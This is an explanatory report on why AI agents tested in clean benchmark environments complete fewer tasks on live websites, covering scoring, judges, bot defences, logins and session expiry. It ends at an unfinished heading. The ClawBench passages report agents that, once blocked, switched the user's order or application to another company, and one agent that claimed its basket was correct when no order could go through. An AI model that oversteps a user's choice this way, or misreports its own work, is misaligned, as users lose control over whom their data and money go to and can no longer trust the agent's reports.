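# Why AI agents that succeed in clean test environments fail on live websites, unreliable services and legacy systems

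## What clean test environments are and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a command line or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). For example, an agent can open an airline's website, find a user's booking and change the flight, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do so. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed it. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks judged complete.

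Most benchmarks run in clean environments, which are isolated test settings that testers can reset and that should behave the same way on every run. At work, agents operate in live environments, the websites, services and systems that other people use and no tester controls. How well an agent's success rate in a clean environment predicts its success rate in a live one depends on what the testers left out.

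### One run of an agent

A run begins with an instruction in ordinary language and a starting point, usually a web page or a folder of code. Software called the harness gives the model its tools, passes it observations and ends the run. On a web task, the model receives a representation of the page and replies with an action, which the harness carries out in a browser.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this loop. At step $t$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ receives the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, I)$, which contains the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far and the instruction $I$. It produces the next action, $a_t = \mathcal{M}(c_t)$, and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ returns a new observation, $o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(o_t, a_t)$. The loop repeats until the model ends the run, typically by giving an answer, or reaches the step limit, which is 15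 in *WebVoyager*. An observation can be a screenshot, the page's HTML code, or its accessibility tree (a compact outline of the buttons, links and text with their roles). The model acts on the page as a person would, by clicking, typing, scrolling or going back.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grades agents differently depending on the task. If the task asks for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by checking for an exact match, looking for required phrases, or asking another language model whether the two mean the same thing. For write tasks, which change something on a server, such as an order or a booking, a program checks the site's database or pages for the change. The agent can take any route that produces the right outcome.

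Clean and live environments differ in $\mathcal{E}$. In WebArena, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On a live site, the formula above is a simplification, because the next page also depends on the time of day, the visitor's location, server load, other customers' recent purchases, and whether the site's software has classified the visitor as a bot.

### Five kinds of test setting

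Recorded pages give the tester the most control. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid workers to demonstrate tasks on 137 real websites and saved the pages and network traffic, so all 2,350 tasks can be replayed offline. At each step, the agent gets the recorded page and the previous actions, and must identify which element the worker used next and what the worker did with it. As He and colleagues point out, this scoring marks an agent wrong for proposing a different but equally good route. Deng and colleagues also cut extraneous steps from the recordings, such as closing a pop-up window.

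Self-hosted sites let the agent move freely again. WebArena consists of working websites that the tester runs on their own machines: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, alongside a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues built them from open-source software, filled them with data sampled from real counterparts, and distribute them in containers, which are packaged, isolated copies of an operating environment that a tester can start afresh for each run. In one example, the agent looks up Pittsburgh's art museums in the Wikipedia copy, plans a route between them on the map, and writes the route into a file on the code-hosting site.

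Replicas imitate particular commercial sites. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues rebuilt 11 of them, including Amazon, Gmail, Uber and United Airlines, under names such as Omnizon and FlyUnified. They held all prices, availability, messages, dates and time zones constant and removed CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs). Each run starts with the user already logged in. The tasks can still be hard. Some of the 112 are impossible by design, such as booking a flight that does not exist, and the agent has to recognise this and say so. The later *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 replicas, many with login forms that the agent must get through itself.

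For programming work, the clean test environment is a container with a fixed code repository. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request and a saved version of the whole codebase, and must produce a patch, which is a file of edits. In the usual run, as *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes it, the agent works on the fix inside a prepared environment, and then official scripts apply the patch and run the tests. At least one test for each problem failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 other tests per problem check that the patch broke nothing else.

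WebVoyager (He et al.), the best-known live benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. It deliberately includes the sites' floating ads, pop-ups and constant updates, on the grounds that a useful agent has to cope with them. But it is still partly cleaned, because it leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA before showing their content.

| Setting | What it fixes | What it lets vary |
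| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded pages (Mind2Web) | Every page and the order in which they appear | Only the agent's prediction of the next step |
| Self-hosted sites (WebArena) | Software, content, starting state | The agent's route and the changes it makes |
| Replicas of real sites (REAL) | Content, prices, dates, login | The agent's route, plus any delay or error that the tester switches on |
| Container with a code repository (SWE-bench) | Code version, installed software, tests | The agent's commands and its patch |
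| Live sites (WebVoyager) | Wording of the task, starting page, step limit | Content, layout, prices, speed, pop-ups, regional versions, bot checks |

None of these settings makes a whole run repeatable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark of ten purpose-built websites, generates each site from a fixed seed, so the same actions always produce the same pages and the same verdict. But the model can still take different actions on the next run, because its output is partly random and its provider's API can vary.

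### Why testers remove disorder

A strong reason to keep a test environment fixed is that it allows fair comparison. A benchmark exists to show whether agent A is better than agent B, or whether this month's version beats last month's. If the two runs meet different websites, the difference in score reflects the sites as well as the agents, so two published scores on the same live benchmark may not be comparable. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, show how small the causes can be. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed calendar dates that have since passed, so later testers moved them forward, each in their own way and often without saying how. A date further in the future takes more clicks to reach in a calendar widget, which makes the task harder. The sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and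 visitors in the European Union get cookie banners that an American run may never meet. CAPTCHAs, rate limits (caps on how many requests a visitor may send) and temporary outages also affect some runs and not others.

Automatic grading also needs a stable environment. When testers fill the database themselves, they know the correct answer and can check it with a short script. On live websites, He and colleagues could write down a complete and stable answer for only 22.3% of their tasks. The rest had many acceptable answers or answers that changed, as flight prices do, so they relied mainly on human judges. The problem is worse for tasks like those in *WebChoreArena* (2025), such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages, because listings and review counts on a live shop change often enough to make the reference answer wrong.

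Testing on replicas is also safer. An agent that shops on a real site may spend real money, and one that sends messages may send them to real people. Garg and colleagues give this as a reason for building replicas. They add that nobody outside the company can make a production website run out of stock to see how an agent reacts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) renames its stand-ins (Gmail becomes MailHub, Booking.com becomes TravelHub), partly so that an agent that closes a tab does not go to the real service.

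Clean environments also take less work to run repeatedly, which matters most for training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks many times and receiving a reward for each success, so the environment must return to the same starting point before each attempt. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by restoring a fresh database from a read-only snapshot, so that changes made in one attempt don't carry over to the next. No airline or bank offers anything similar. Building a clean environment can still take a lot of work, however. *WebHarbor* took 57 contributors about five months, with two or three rounds of human review for each site.

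These controls make tests repeatable but less realistic. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled sites as unrealistically clean because they lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. Akkil and colleagues add that they also lack awkward page components, such as elaborate date pickers, endlessly scrolling lists and content embedded from other sites. With effort, builders can make the sites more realistic, but only up to a point, because nobody can rebuild all of Amazon. WebHarbor's builders therefore start from a list of tasks and reconstruct the pages, data and functions that those tasks need. Anything else is likely to be missing or shallow, and the list can't include problems that nobody foresaw.

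Clean test environments are a reasonable way to compare how well two agents plan or how accurately they read a page, but they are less useful for predicting whether an agent will finish a job on a website that has recently changed.

### What a clean environment takes for granted

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) names three simplifying assumptions behind current web benchmarks: the infrastructure never fails, nobody tries to manipulate the agent, and pages never change. The design of the benchmarks above implies a few more. The combined list below also covers code repositories.

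- The agent already has access. REAL opens with the user logged in, and WebVoyager skips sites that would ask.
- Pages and APIs stay the same. A button or a parameter that existed when the testers wrote the task still exists, in the same place and under the same name.
- Services answer. Requests do not time out, servers do not return errors, and pages load completely.
- The data is correct. The price on the page is the price at checkout, and no text on the page is there to mislead the agent.
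- The dependencies (the other software that a program needs in order to run) are installed. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained, and threw out every candidate task that produced installation or runtime errors. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) counts an environment as valid only if the code installs correctly and the project's own tests pass with few or no failures; in SWE-bench, people had done that preparation by hand.
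- The tester can reset every run. A wrong order disappears when the next run starts.

Some clean benchmarks don't make all six assumptions. For example, WebHarbor tests logins, and REAL lets testers switch on delays and errors. But each assumption is the default in at least one benchmark, and an agent can get a high success rate there without being tested on cases where the assumption is false.

### One flight, rebooked twice

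In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to move her Tuesday flight to Thursday, on the same route, for at most $80 extra. Airline sites are a common setting for agent tests. REAL's FlyUnified lets an agent search for flights, select seats, book tickets and manage itineraries, and *WebAnything* (2026) lists United, Delta, Ryanair and Qatar Airways among its 244 site copies.

In a replica built like FlyUnified, the harness opens a configuration address and the site appears with the traveller's account already open. The site's date is preset, and Thursday's flights and fares are the same ones every earlier agent saw. The agent finds the booking, picks a Thursday flight that costs $60 more, confirms, and goes to a special address that signals the end of the run. A script then checks the changes in the browser's stored data against a list of expected values, such as the new date and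 the right passenger. If they all match, the task counts as complete. The tester then visits another address, which clears the changes and restores the Tuesday booking.

On the airline's real site, any of the following problems can occur, and an unlucky traveller's agent might run into several in one session.

The site asks for a password and then for a code sent to the traveller's phone, which the agent cannot read. Or a bot check stops the agent before the login form loads. Either way, the assumption of access fails before the agent sees any flights.

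Suppose the traveller types in the code herself. A cookie banner covers half the page, and the option to change a flight has moved from "My trips" to a new menu because live pages change. Services can also fail. After the agent finds the option and chooses a flight, the seat map hangs and then shows a server error, so the agent has to work out whether to wait, reload or start over. It reloads, and the results now show a Thursday fare at $60 extra. That figure is an hour old, and the current difference is $110, which is above the traveller's limit. Nothing on the results page shows that the fare is out of date, so an agent that does not check the total again at the payment step will overspend.

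Suppose the traveller's employer makes its agents book through an in-house program instead of the website. The assumption about installed software then fails, because the program depends on an old library that no longer installs on the current machine. Once someone has fixed that, the program's request to the airline's API fails because it uses a parameter that the airline has since renamed.

The agent clicks the confirm button, the last step, and the page freezes. The agent can't tell whether the change went through, so clicking again may charge the traveller twice and leaving may lose the seat. In the replica, the tester would reset the site and run the task again. The airline's live site can't be reset, and someone else may already have taken the Tuesday seat.

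## How much lower agents score on live websites

Agents complete far fewer tasks on live websites than in the best-known clean environments. Most comparisons also change the tasks or the scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the websites themselves.

### ClawBench: write tasks on 144 live sites

Changing a flight, as in the example above, is a write task. Live benchmarks such as WebVoyager mostly consist of lookup tasks, because an agent that succeeds at a write task leaves a real order or application behind. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works around this problem and tests eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering food, applying for a job or getting an insurance quote. Each agent receives an invented user's address, date of birth, CV and email password, a fake credit card, and an instruction to finish the task without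 asking for confirmation.

Before any agent tries a task, a person completes it in the same browser setup and identifies the final request, the message that would place the order or send the application. When an agent's browser later sends a matching request, the software records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the server. Everything before that point, including searches, logins and forms, happens on the real site. In the human runs, the software blocked every final request without blocking any ordinary page loads. The team also checked whether any irreversible requests got through in the agents' runs. Of 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a server, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and a manual check found that none committed the agent to anything irreversible.

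This method only works when a single request makes the irreversible change. ClawBench therefore excludes tasks that have several irreversible steps, involve real payments the software could not intercept, or use sites that require a phone code or government ID. In that respect, its tasks are easier than the ones people would actually give an agent.

For each run, the harness records a video, a screenshot of every step, the network traffic, the model's messages, and the clicks and keystrokes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares these records with the human run and passes or fails the agent. The agent may take a different route from the human as long as it submits equivalent details.

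| Model | Success rate | Median tool calls | Median duration | Failed at the 30-minute limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 9.9 min | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 10.4 min | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 28.9 min | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 12.0 min | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 9.6 min | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 15.5 min | 35.3% |
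| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.3 min | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.6 min | 7.2% |

All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. The tasks were possible for people, who took a median of 4.4 minutes per task. Results varied a lot by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. All eight models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

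GPT-5.4's score is probably a poor measure of how well it uses websites. Its median run made four tool calls and no web requests, so at least half of its runs ended before loading a page. The model itself ended 85 of its 153 runs. A different harness or prompt might have produced a very different score.

### Where the ClawBench runs went wrong

Most of the other models did attempt the tasks. Among runs that got started, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, and Gemini 3 Flash made 45 and 74. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the long failures to loops in which the agent keeps retrying a bot check, rereading the same page or attempting the same submission. But across all of Sonnet 4.6's runs, a typical failure took less time than a typical success (540 seconds compared with 698), presumably because some of the failures ended very early.

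Many failed runs got almost to the end. For six of the eight models, a large group of failures reached the final confirmation step without sending the request. The team read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs by hand and found seven that stopped just short of submitting. Eight ran into anti-bot defences, five got stuck at a login or sign-up page, four chose the wrong product, three went round in loops and two made up information that the user had not supplied. (Some runs had more than one problem.)

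Zhang and colleagues call the late stops "last-mile hesitation", a name that may read too much into them. In their main example, the agent puts a cleanser and a serum into a shopping basket and opens the checkout page. The published trace breaks off while the agent is typing the street address, 173 seconds into a 30-minute time limit. It doesn't show the model ending the run, so a fault in the harness would explain the stop equally well.

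Another run shows why testers can't rely on an agent's own report of what it did. Sonnet 4.6 was ordering a Big Mac and 20-piece McNuggets on DoorDash, and concluded that both items in the basket were correct. It then reached the checkout page, but the request its browser sent lacked the basket's ID, so no order could have gone through.

Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The Sonnet 4.6 result is reassuring because the judge passed 51 runs, the humans passed 53, and 47 of these were the same runs. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, the humans passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, which is possible only if they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the humans 91.5% of the time. Unless the published figures contain a mistake, the judge was no use for telling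 GPT-5.4's successes from its failures, although its overall pass rate was close to the humans'.

About half of the passes also depend on the judge's reading of records other than an intercepted final request. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 of 1,224 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 passes had no such request to check. The rules allow this in some cases, for example when an agent has done everything correctly up to a phone-verification step.

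### Simulated chores and real ones

Agents score low on ClawBench's live websites, but the benchmark has no clean version, so it doesn't measure how far their scores drop. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same models score much higher on clean benchmarks such as WebArena, but those benchmarks use different tasks and don't consist mainly of long forms and purchases.

*WebChoreArena* offers a closer comparison because it tested three models on both simulated and real websites. Its 532 simulated tasks are tedious jobs on WebArena's self-hosted sites, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. The researchers wrote another 70 chores for real websites.

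| Model | Simulated sites | Real sites | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

The models rank in the same order on both sets, which is some evidence that clean environments are good for ranking agents. GPT-4o's apparent improvement is four successes in 70 tasks, so it is probably noise. GPT-5's 17-point fall is less likely to be due to chance, because with 70 tasks its live score is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

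However, the real tasks are not copies of the simulated ones, and there is no independent measure of which set is harder. The simulated tasks are not easy. Students who tried a sample of them got 50.2% right, and most of their wrong answers came from missing an instruction or miscounting. According to the paper, changing content also made answers on the real sites hard to verify, and many sites blocked the agents. The paper gives no count of the tasks affected by either problem, so their effect can't be subtracted from the 17 points.

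### Live benchmarks that disagree with each other

Yuan and colleagues report that Browser Use, an open-source web agent, claims a success rate of about 90% on WebVoyager but gets only 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the gap suggests that the disorder of live websites is not the main factor setting the scores.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, compared with 15 websites in WebVoyager. People judged the results. Most of the recent agents tested did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7.

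Part of the 60-point difference comes from how Browser Use's makers arrived at the WebVoyager figure. According to Akkil and colleagues, the makers removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. They then had people recheck only the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, which could raise the score but not lower it.

The harness also affects the score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 22 combinations of model and harness on Online-Mind2Web, and the best, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scores 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 40.0% with Browser Use's harness and 36.7% with SeeAct, but the Browser Use runs cost more than six times as much.

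An agent's score can vary widely even on nominally the same benchmark. OpenAI reported that Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, but Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on a revised version. They replaced questions that a model could probably answer from memory (about 15% of the original tasks), required the agent to use the named website, and generated dates by a fixed rule. They also let a person solve CAPTCHAs and allowed another attempt after an outage, so CAPTCHAs and outages should explain little of the 18-point difference. Harder tasks and stricter judging are more likely causes, but it's difficult to be sure because Akkil and colleagues could not establish which tasks OpenAI had excluded or how it had judged the rest. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

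Even within the revised benchmark, Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. A benchmark with more travel sites would have given it a lower overall score.

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest live scores. Its tasks typically involve three websites and several awkward operations, such as dragging a map or reading a value off a chart. The best of eight agents, a commercial product called Manus, completed 8.0% of the tasks. Logins and bot defences can't explain the low scores, because Xu and colleagues had already excluded 31 of their 139 candidate websites for requiring a login or blocking automated visitors.

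The scoring explains much more, because CAP counts a task as complete only if the answer passes every check. Twelve computer-science graduate students, given an hour per task, completed only 10.0% of tasks, usually because they overlooked one requirement in a long list. With partial credit, the students score 35.0% and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, scores 48.0%, though Comet fully completes only 6.0% of tasks. An 8% success rate is close to the human result on CAP, but on ClawBench a person had completed every task before the agents began.

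### What the gap is made of

Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks in a clean environment and 45% on live websites. This 15-point gap has at least five possible causes, and only some of them have to do with the messiness of live websites.

Task difficulty is probably a large factor. A purchase with a long form gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a question about opening hours, whether the site is live or a test copy. The results for Browser Use and Operator suggest that the choice of tasks and how strictly testers judge them can together change a score by tens of points, even when all the tests use live websites.

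Some websites block agents. Anti-bot defences played a part in eight of the 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs sampled from ClawBench. Whether such failures should count against the agent depends on what the score is for. The cause doesn't matter to a customer whose groceries never arrive, but a developer who wants to know if a new model plans better would rather leave these failures out. ClawBench fails an agent that can't get past a CAPTCHA, CAP drops the websites that block agents, and Akkil and colleagues let a human solve the puzzle, so the same agent could score differently under each approach.

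Tasks also expire, for example when a website removes a function that a task depends on, and even a capable agent scores zero on an expired task. *WebCanvas* (2024) retried 780 tasks from Mind2Web on the live sites and found that 96 (12%) had expired. It discarded another 142 because their wording was ambiguous or their key steps were hard to define. Yuan and colleagues describe the 12% as one year's loss, and report that nearly half of Mind2Web's original tasks were out of date within two years. Having a person complete each task shortly before the agent attempts it, as in ClawBench, gives some protection against expired tasks.

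Automatic judges sometimes pass failed runs and fail successful ones. Akkil and colleagues cite disagreement of 20–40% between automatic judges and human annotators on WebVoyager, and Yuan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's on only 68% of agent runs. But Xu and colleagues found 96% agreement between their judge and people on a sample of 50 tasks, and human annotators using Akkil and colleagues' written criteria agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

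Clean scores also contain errors. *WebChoreArena* reviewed WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found that about 134 had faulty reference answers, ambiguous instructions or unreliable scoring. These make up a fifth of the 684 tasks considered, so even a perfect agent would score only around 80%. An agent's clean score may therefore be too low, which makes the gap between clean and live scores look smaller than it is.

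The remaining cause, and the one people usually have in mind, is mistakes the agent makes because a live page or service behaves in a way that a clean one would not.

A simple calculation shows how much the other factors can do on their own. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent completes when the task still exists and the site lets it in. Let $e$ be the share of tasks that have expired and $b$ the share on sites that refuse the agent, with no overlap between them. The true completion rate on live sites is then

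$$q = (1 - e - b)\,p.$$

If the judge wrongly fails a share $m$ of the successful runs and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the unsuccessful ones, the measured success rate is

$$r = q(1 - m) + (1 - q)f.$$

For the agent with $p = 0.60$, let $e$ be WebCanvas's 12%, and let $b = 0.10$, $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$, which are invented but not extreme values. Then $q = 0.78 \times 0.60 = 0.468$, and $r = 0.468 \times 0.90 + 0.532 \times 0.05 \approx 0.448$. The measured score falls from 60% to 45%, although the agent is as good at using live pages as clean ones. Some of the drop comes from live sites refusing agents, but none of it comes from the agent misreading a pop-up or mishandling an error.

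The calculation also assumes that tasks are equally hard in both settings. If the live tasks are easier, the measured gap can be small even when messy conditions lower scores a lot. The 17 points that GPT-5 lost in WebChoreArena's comparison are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of those conditions.

None of the comparisons above comes close to isolating the effect of using a live website. That would require running the same agent, in the same harness, on the same tasks, several times each on a website and on a faithful copy of it. People would then have to check whether each run was scored correctly and sort the failures by cause.

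### METR's ratings of messy tasks

The research organisation METR has studied messy conditions without using live websites. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that the original results came from 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, all of which a program can score.

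In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR describes how two contractors and one researcher labelled its tasks for "messiness factors", properties that METR expected to make a task more difficult. Models tended to have low success rates on long, messy tasks and higher success rates on short, tidy ones.

This is consistent with mess causing failure, but task length may also be the cause, because messier tasks tended to take people longer and the set contained very few short, messy ones. Researchers can try to correct for length by checking whether models do worse on messy tasks than length alone would predict, but they then need to know how difficulty depends on length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases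 between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steeply. METR's method assumes a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. A correction based on that line would predict the wrong success rate for some task lengths, and part of the error could look like an effect of mess.

METR also notes that it chose the factors partly because it thought they mattered for the performance of the models of the time, so the ratings may exaggerate how much messiness matters in general. It expects adjustments based on the ratings to work less well for models released long before or after the 2025 analysis.

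## Logins, expiring sessions, verification codes and bot defences

Before an agent can change a flight or place an order, the website has to let it in and recognise it as acting for the user. Clean test environments usually leave out this step. On a live website, the agent has to pass a series of checks and can fail any of them.

| Step | What the agent sees | How agents tend to fail | In clean benchmarks? |
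| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The site scores the visitor | Nothing, or a refusal or blank page | They sit idle or reload | Usually not |
| The site shows a challenge | A CAPTCHA, or a button to press and hold | They keep retrying or move to another website | Usually not (REAL removes CAPTCHAs) |
| The site asks for credentials | A login or sign-up form | They stop partway through | Sometimes (in WebHarbor, but REAL starts logged in) |
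| The site asks for a second factor | A request for a code from a phone or email | They can't get the code | Usually not |
| The site issues a session token | Nothing | They rarely fail here | Yes, if the site has a working login |
| The session expires | A login page instead of the expected one | They lose unsaved work or misread the page | Usually not, because runs are short |

### Scores the visitor never sees

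Many websites use bot-management software, which admits, challenges or blocks each visitor based on signals such as the browser, the account, the reputation of the network address and the visitor's behaviour on the page. Often it does this without showing a puzzle. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that silently gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The default threshold for acceptance is 0.5, and each website can either turn away visitors who score below it or require more proof of identity.

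Ousat and colleagues crawled the landing pages of 350,174 heavily visited sites, looking for the code of four major bot-detection products. They found at least one on 35,786 sites (10%), and 67% of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The 10% is a lower bound, since websites tend to put these checks on login, sign-up and checkout pages rather than landing pages. The survey also omits other vendors, including PerimeterX, whose software stopped an agent on Zillow in ClawBench. However, a site that has the code doesn't necessarily block anyone.

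An agent with a low score may see an error, a blank page or a form that fails without explanation. Neither the agent nor a developer who reads the log afterwards can easily tell whether the site refused the agent or was broken.

Researchers can't use saved CAPTCHA images to test invisible scoring such as reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and bases its score on the visitor's browser, account and behaviour during the session. In an image test, the tester checks a model's answers to stored puzzles against the correct ones. Ousat and colleagues point out that an earlier test of this kind measures perception, not whether a live service would let the model in. A model could solve every saved puzzle and still be blocked before reaching a checkout page, or get in without seeing a puzzle even if it had failed all the saved ones.

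Saving the whole page doesn't solve the problem either, because Google computes the risk score on its own servers. A test page connected to the real service also needs a history of visits, because risk scoring relies on past traffic. Ousat and colleagues kept theirs public for more than eight months before the final tests, with ordinary visits several times a week.

A clean environment can imitate refusals, for example by returning a block page on one visit in five. This is a good way to test how an agent responds, but it doesn't measure how often live websites would refuse the agent, because the tester sets the refusal rate.

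### Challenges, passwords and codes

Agents that see a bot challenge often recognise it but respond badly. In one ClawBench run, GLM-5 had to apply for a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto through Zillow. The home page showed a dialog that required visitors to press and hold a button to confirm that they were human. GLM-5 correctly identified the dialog as a bot defence but kept trying anyway. It then went to a different rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box, and went idle after 41 turns and nearly 12 minutes.

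When a website blocks an agent, switching to another site can be worse than stopping. Zhang and colleagues found runs in which agents replaced Uber Eats with DoorDash or SkipTheDishes, and one in which an agent replaced a Zillow rental application with a contact message on another site. A user could end up with an order from a company they didn't choose, and that company would have their address. Reporting the block and asking the user what to do would usually be better. ClawBench's instruction to finish without asking for confirmation may discourage agents from asking, so they might switch less often in ordinary use.

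A login form is fairly easy to fill in if the agent has the password, but agents still get stuck there. On Instacart, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the user's email address but never reached the checkout. ClawBench starts each run with a fresh browser profile, so the agent looks like someone logging in from a new device, and many sites ask new devices for a verification code. An agent using a person's everyday browser may get fewer of these requests.

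A verification code is a second factor, a proof of identity required in addition to the password so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. ClawBench leaves out tasks with compulsory phone codes or identity checks, but verification still blocked tasks on five sites, including Crunchyroll and Asana. These sites required a one-time code, an email confirmation or saved billing details at the last step, so an agent could fill in every form correctly and still fail.

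An agent with access to the user's mailbox can read a code that arrives by email. But anyone who takes control of the agent has both the password and the code, which defeats much of the purpose of the second factor. If the code goes to a phone, the user normally has to supply it.

### When the session runs out

After a successful login, the website issues a session token, a long random string that the browser stores and sends back with each request. The site uses the token to identify the user's account. Anyone who obtains the token can act as the user until it expires, so websites limit how long it lasts. A session can end after a period without requests, called an idle timeout, or at a fixed time even if the user is still active.

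Both limits cause more trouble for agents than for people because agents are slower. In ClawBench, GLM-5's median run lasted more than six times as long as a person's. A session long enough for a person may therefore be too short for an agent. An agent that spends a long time on one website can also trigger an idle timeout on another.

Under a fixed limit, the number of logins grows with the length of the task. If a task takes time $T$ and each session lasts $L$, the agent needs $\lceil T/L \rceil$ sessions (rounding up), and so the number of renewed logins after the first is

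$$n = \lceil T/L \rceil - 1.$$

If sessions expire after 30 minutes, an agent can finish a 20-minute task without logging in again, but a six-hour task requires $360/30 - 1 = 11$ repeat logins. If each repeat login works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 work is $0.95^{11} \approx 57\%$. If each one requires a phone code, the user must be available 11 times to supply it.

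The agent may also lose work each time a session ends. Suppose the six hours consist of 30 forms that take 12 minutes each, and the website discards unfinished forms. The agent can complete two forms per session but loses the six minutes spent on the third. It now needs 15 sessions and 14 renewed logins, and the job takes 7 hours 24 minutes even if logging in takes no time. If a single form takes longer than 30 minutes, the agent can never finish it. An agent that knew about the limit could save drafts or log in again before starting a form, but many websites give no warning or give one only shortly before the session ends.

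An expired session can also produce wrong answers without an error. Websites often respond to one by sending the visitor to a login page with the status code 200, which means the request succeeded. A model that reads the page will probably notice the password field, but an agent that uses a script to collect 40 order records may save 40 copies of the login page, or find no orders and report that the account has none.

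When De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues surveyed merchants' websites for *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), their software classified a CAPTCHA page and a waiting-room page as readable home pages because both had arrived with HTTP status 200. An AI assistant audited the results and changed the classification of 14 of 1,110 observations, some of them for other reasons. This is a low error rate, but the software only looked at home pages, without logging in.

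Current benchmarks are poor at detecting these failures. ClawBench stops every run after 30 minutes, so a 30-minute session that starts during the run can't expire before the end. The failure types that Zhang and colleagues counted don't include expiry either. Session expiry would be easier to add to a clean environment than invisible scoring. The tester could set the replica's sessions to last five minutes and check whether the agent notices, logs in again and recovers its work.

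### How often websites refuse an agent

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues measured refusals without testing an agent's abilities. On 30 September 2026, they used two programs that openly identified themselves to request the home pages of 555 merchants. One was a simple client that downloads a page's code, and the other was a headless browser, which loads the full page without a visible window. Neither tried to get past a barrier.

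At 105 sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page, in some cases because the site timed out or returned an almost empty page. Seventy-six sites (13.7%) actively challenged or refused both programs, and 119 (21.4%) did so to at least one. Neither program could read the home page at 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites. Travel, the sector in the flight example, is therefore one of the worst for an agent that identifies itself, though the travel figure comes from only 35 sites.

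Twelve sites published a file called llms.txt, which is meant to help language models use a website, but neither program could read their home pages.

These figures are broadly in line with the 22% of candidate websites that CAP excluded for requiring a login or blocking automated visitors. The ClawBench figure of 8 in 26 isn't directly comparable because it is a share of failed runs, not visits. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

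The census probably understates how many tasks run into a barrier, because defences are often stricter on booking and login pages than on home pages. It may overstate the problem for well-known commercial agents, which some websites recognise and let in. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested from a single location in Canada and didn't send requests from a program that hid its identity, so they can't tell whether the websites' defences were responding to agents in particular, to all automated visitors, or to visitors from the network they used.

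### Separating a refusal from a mistake

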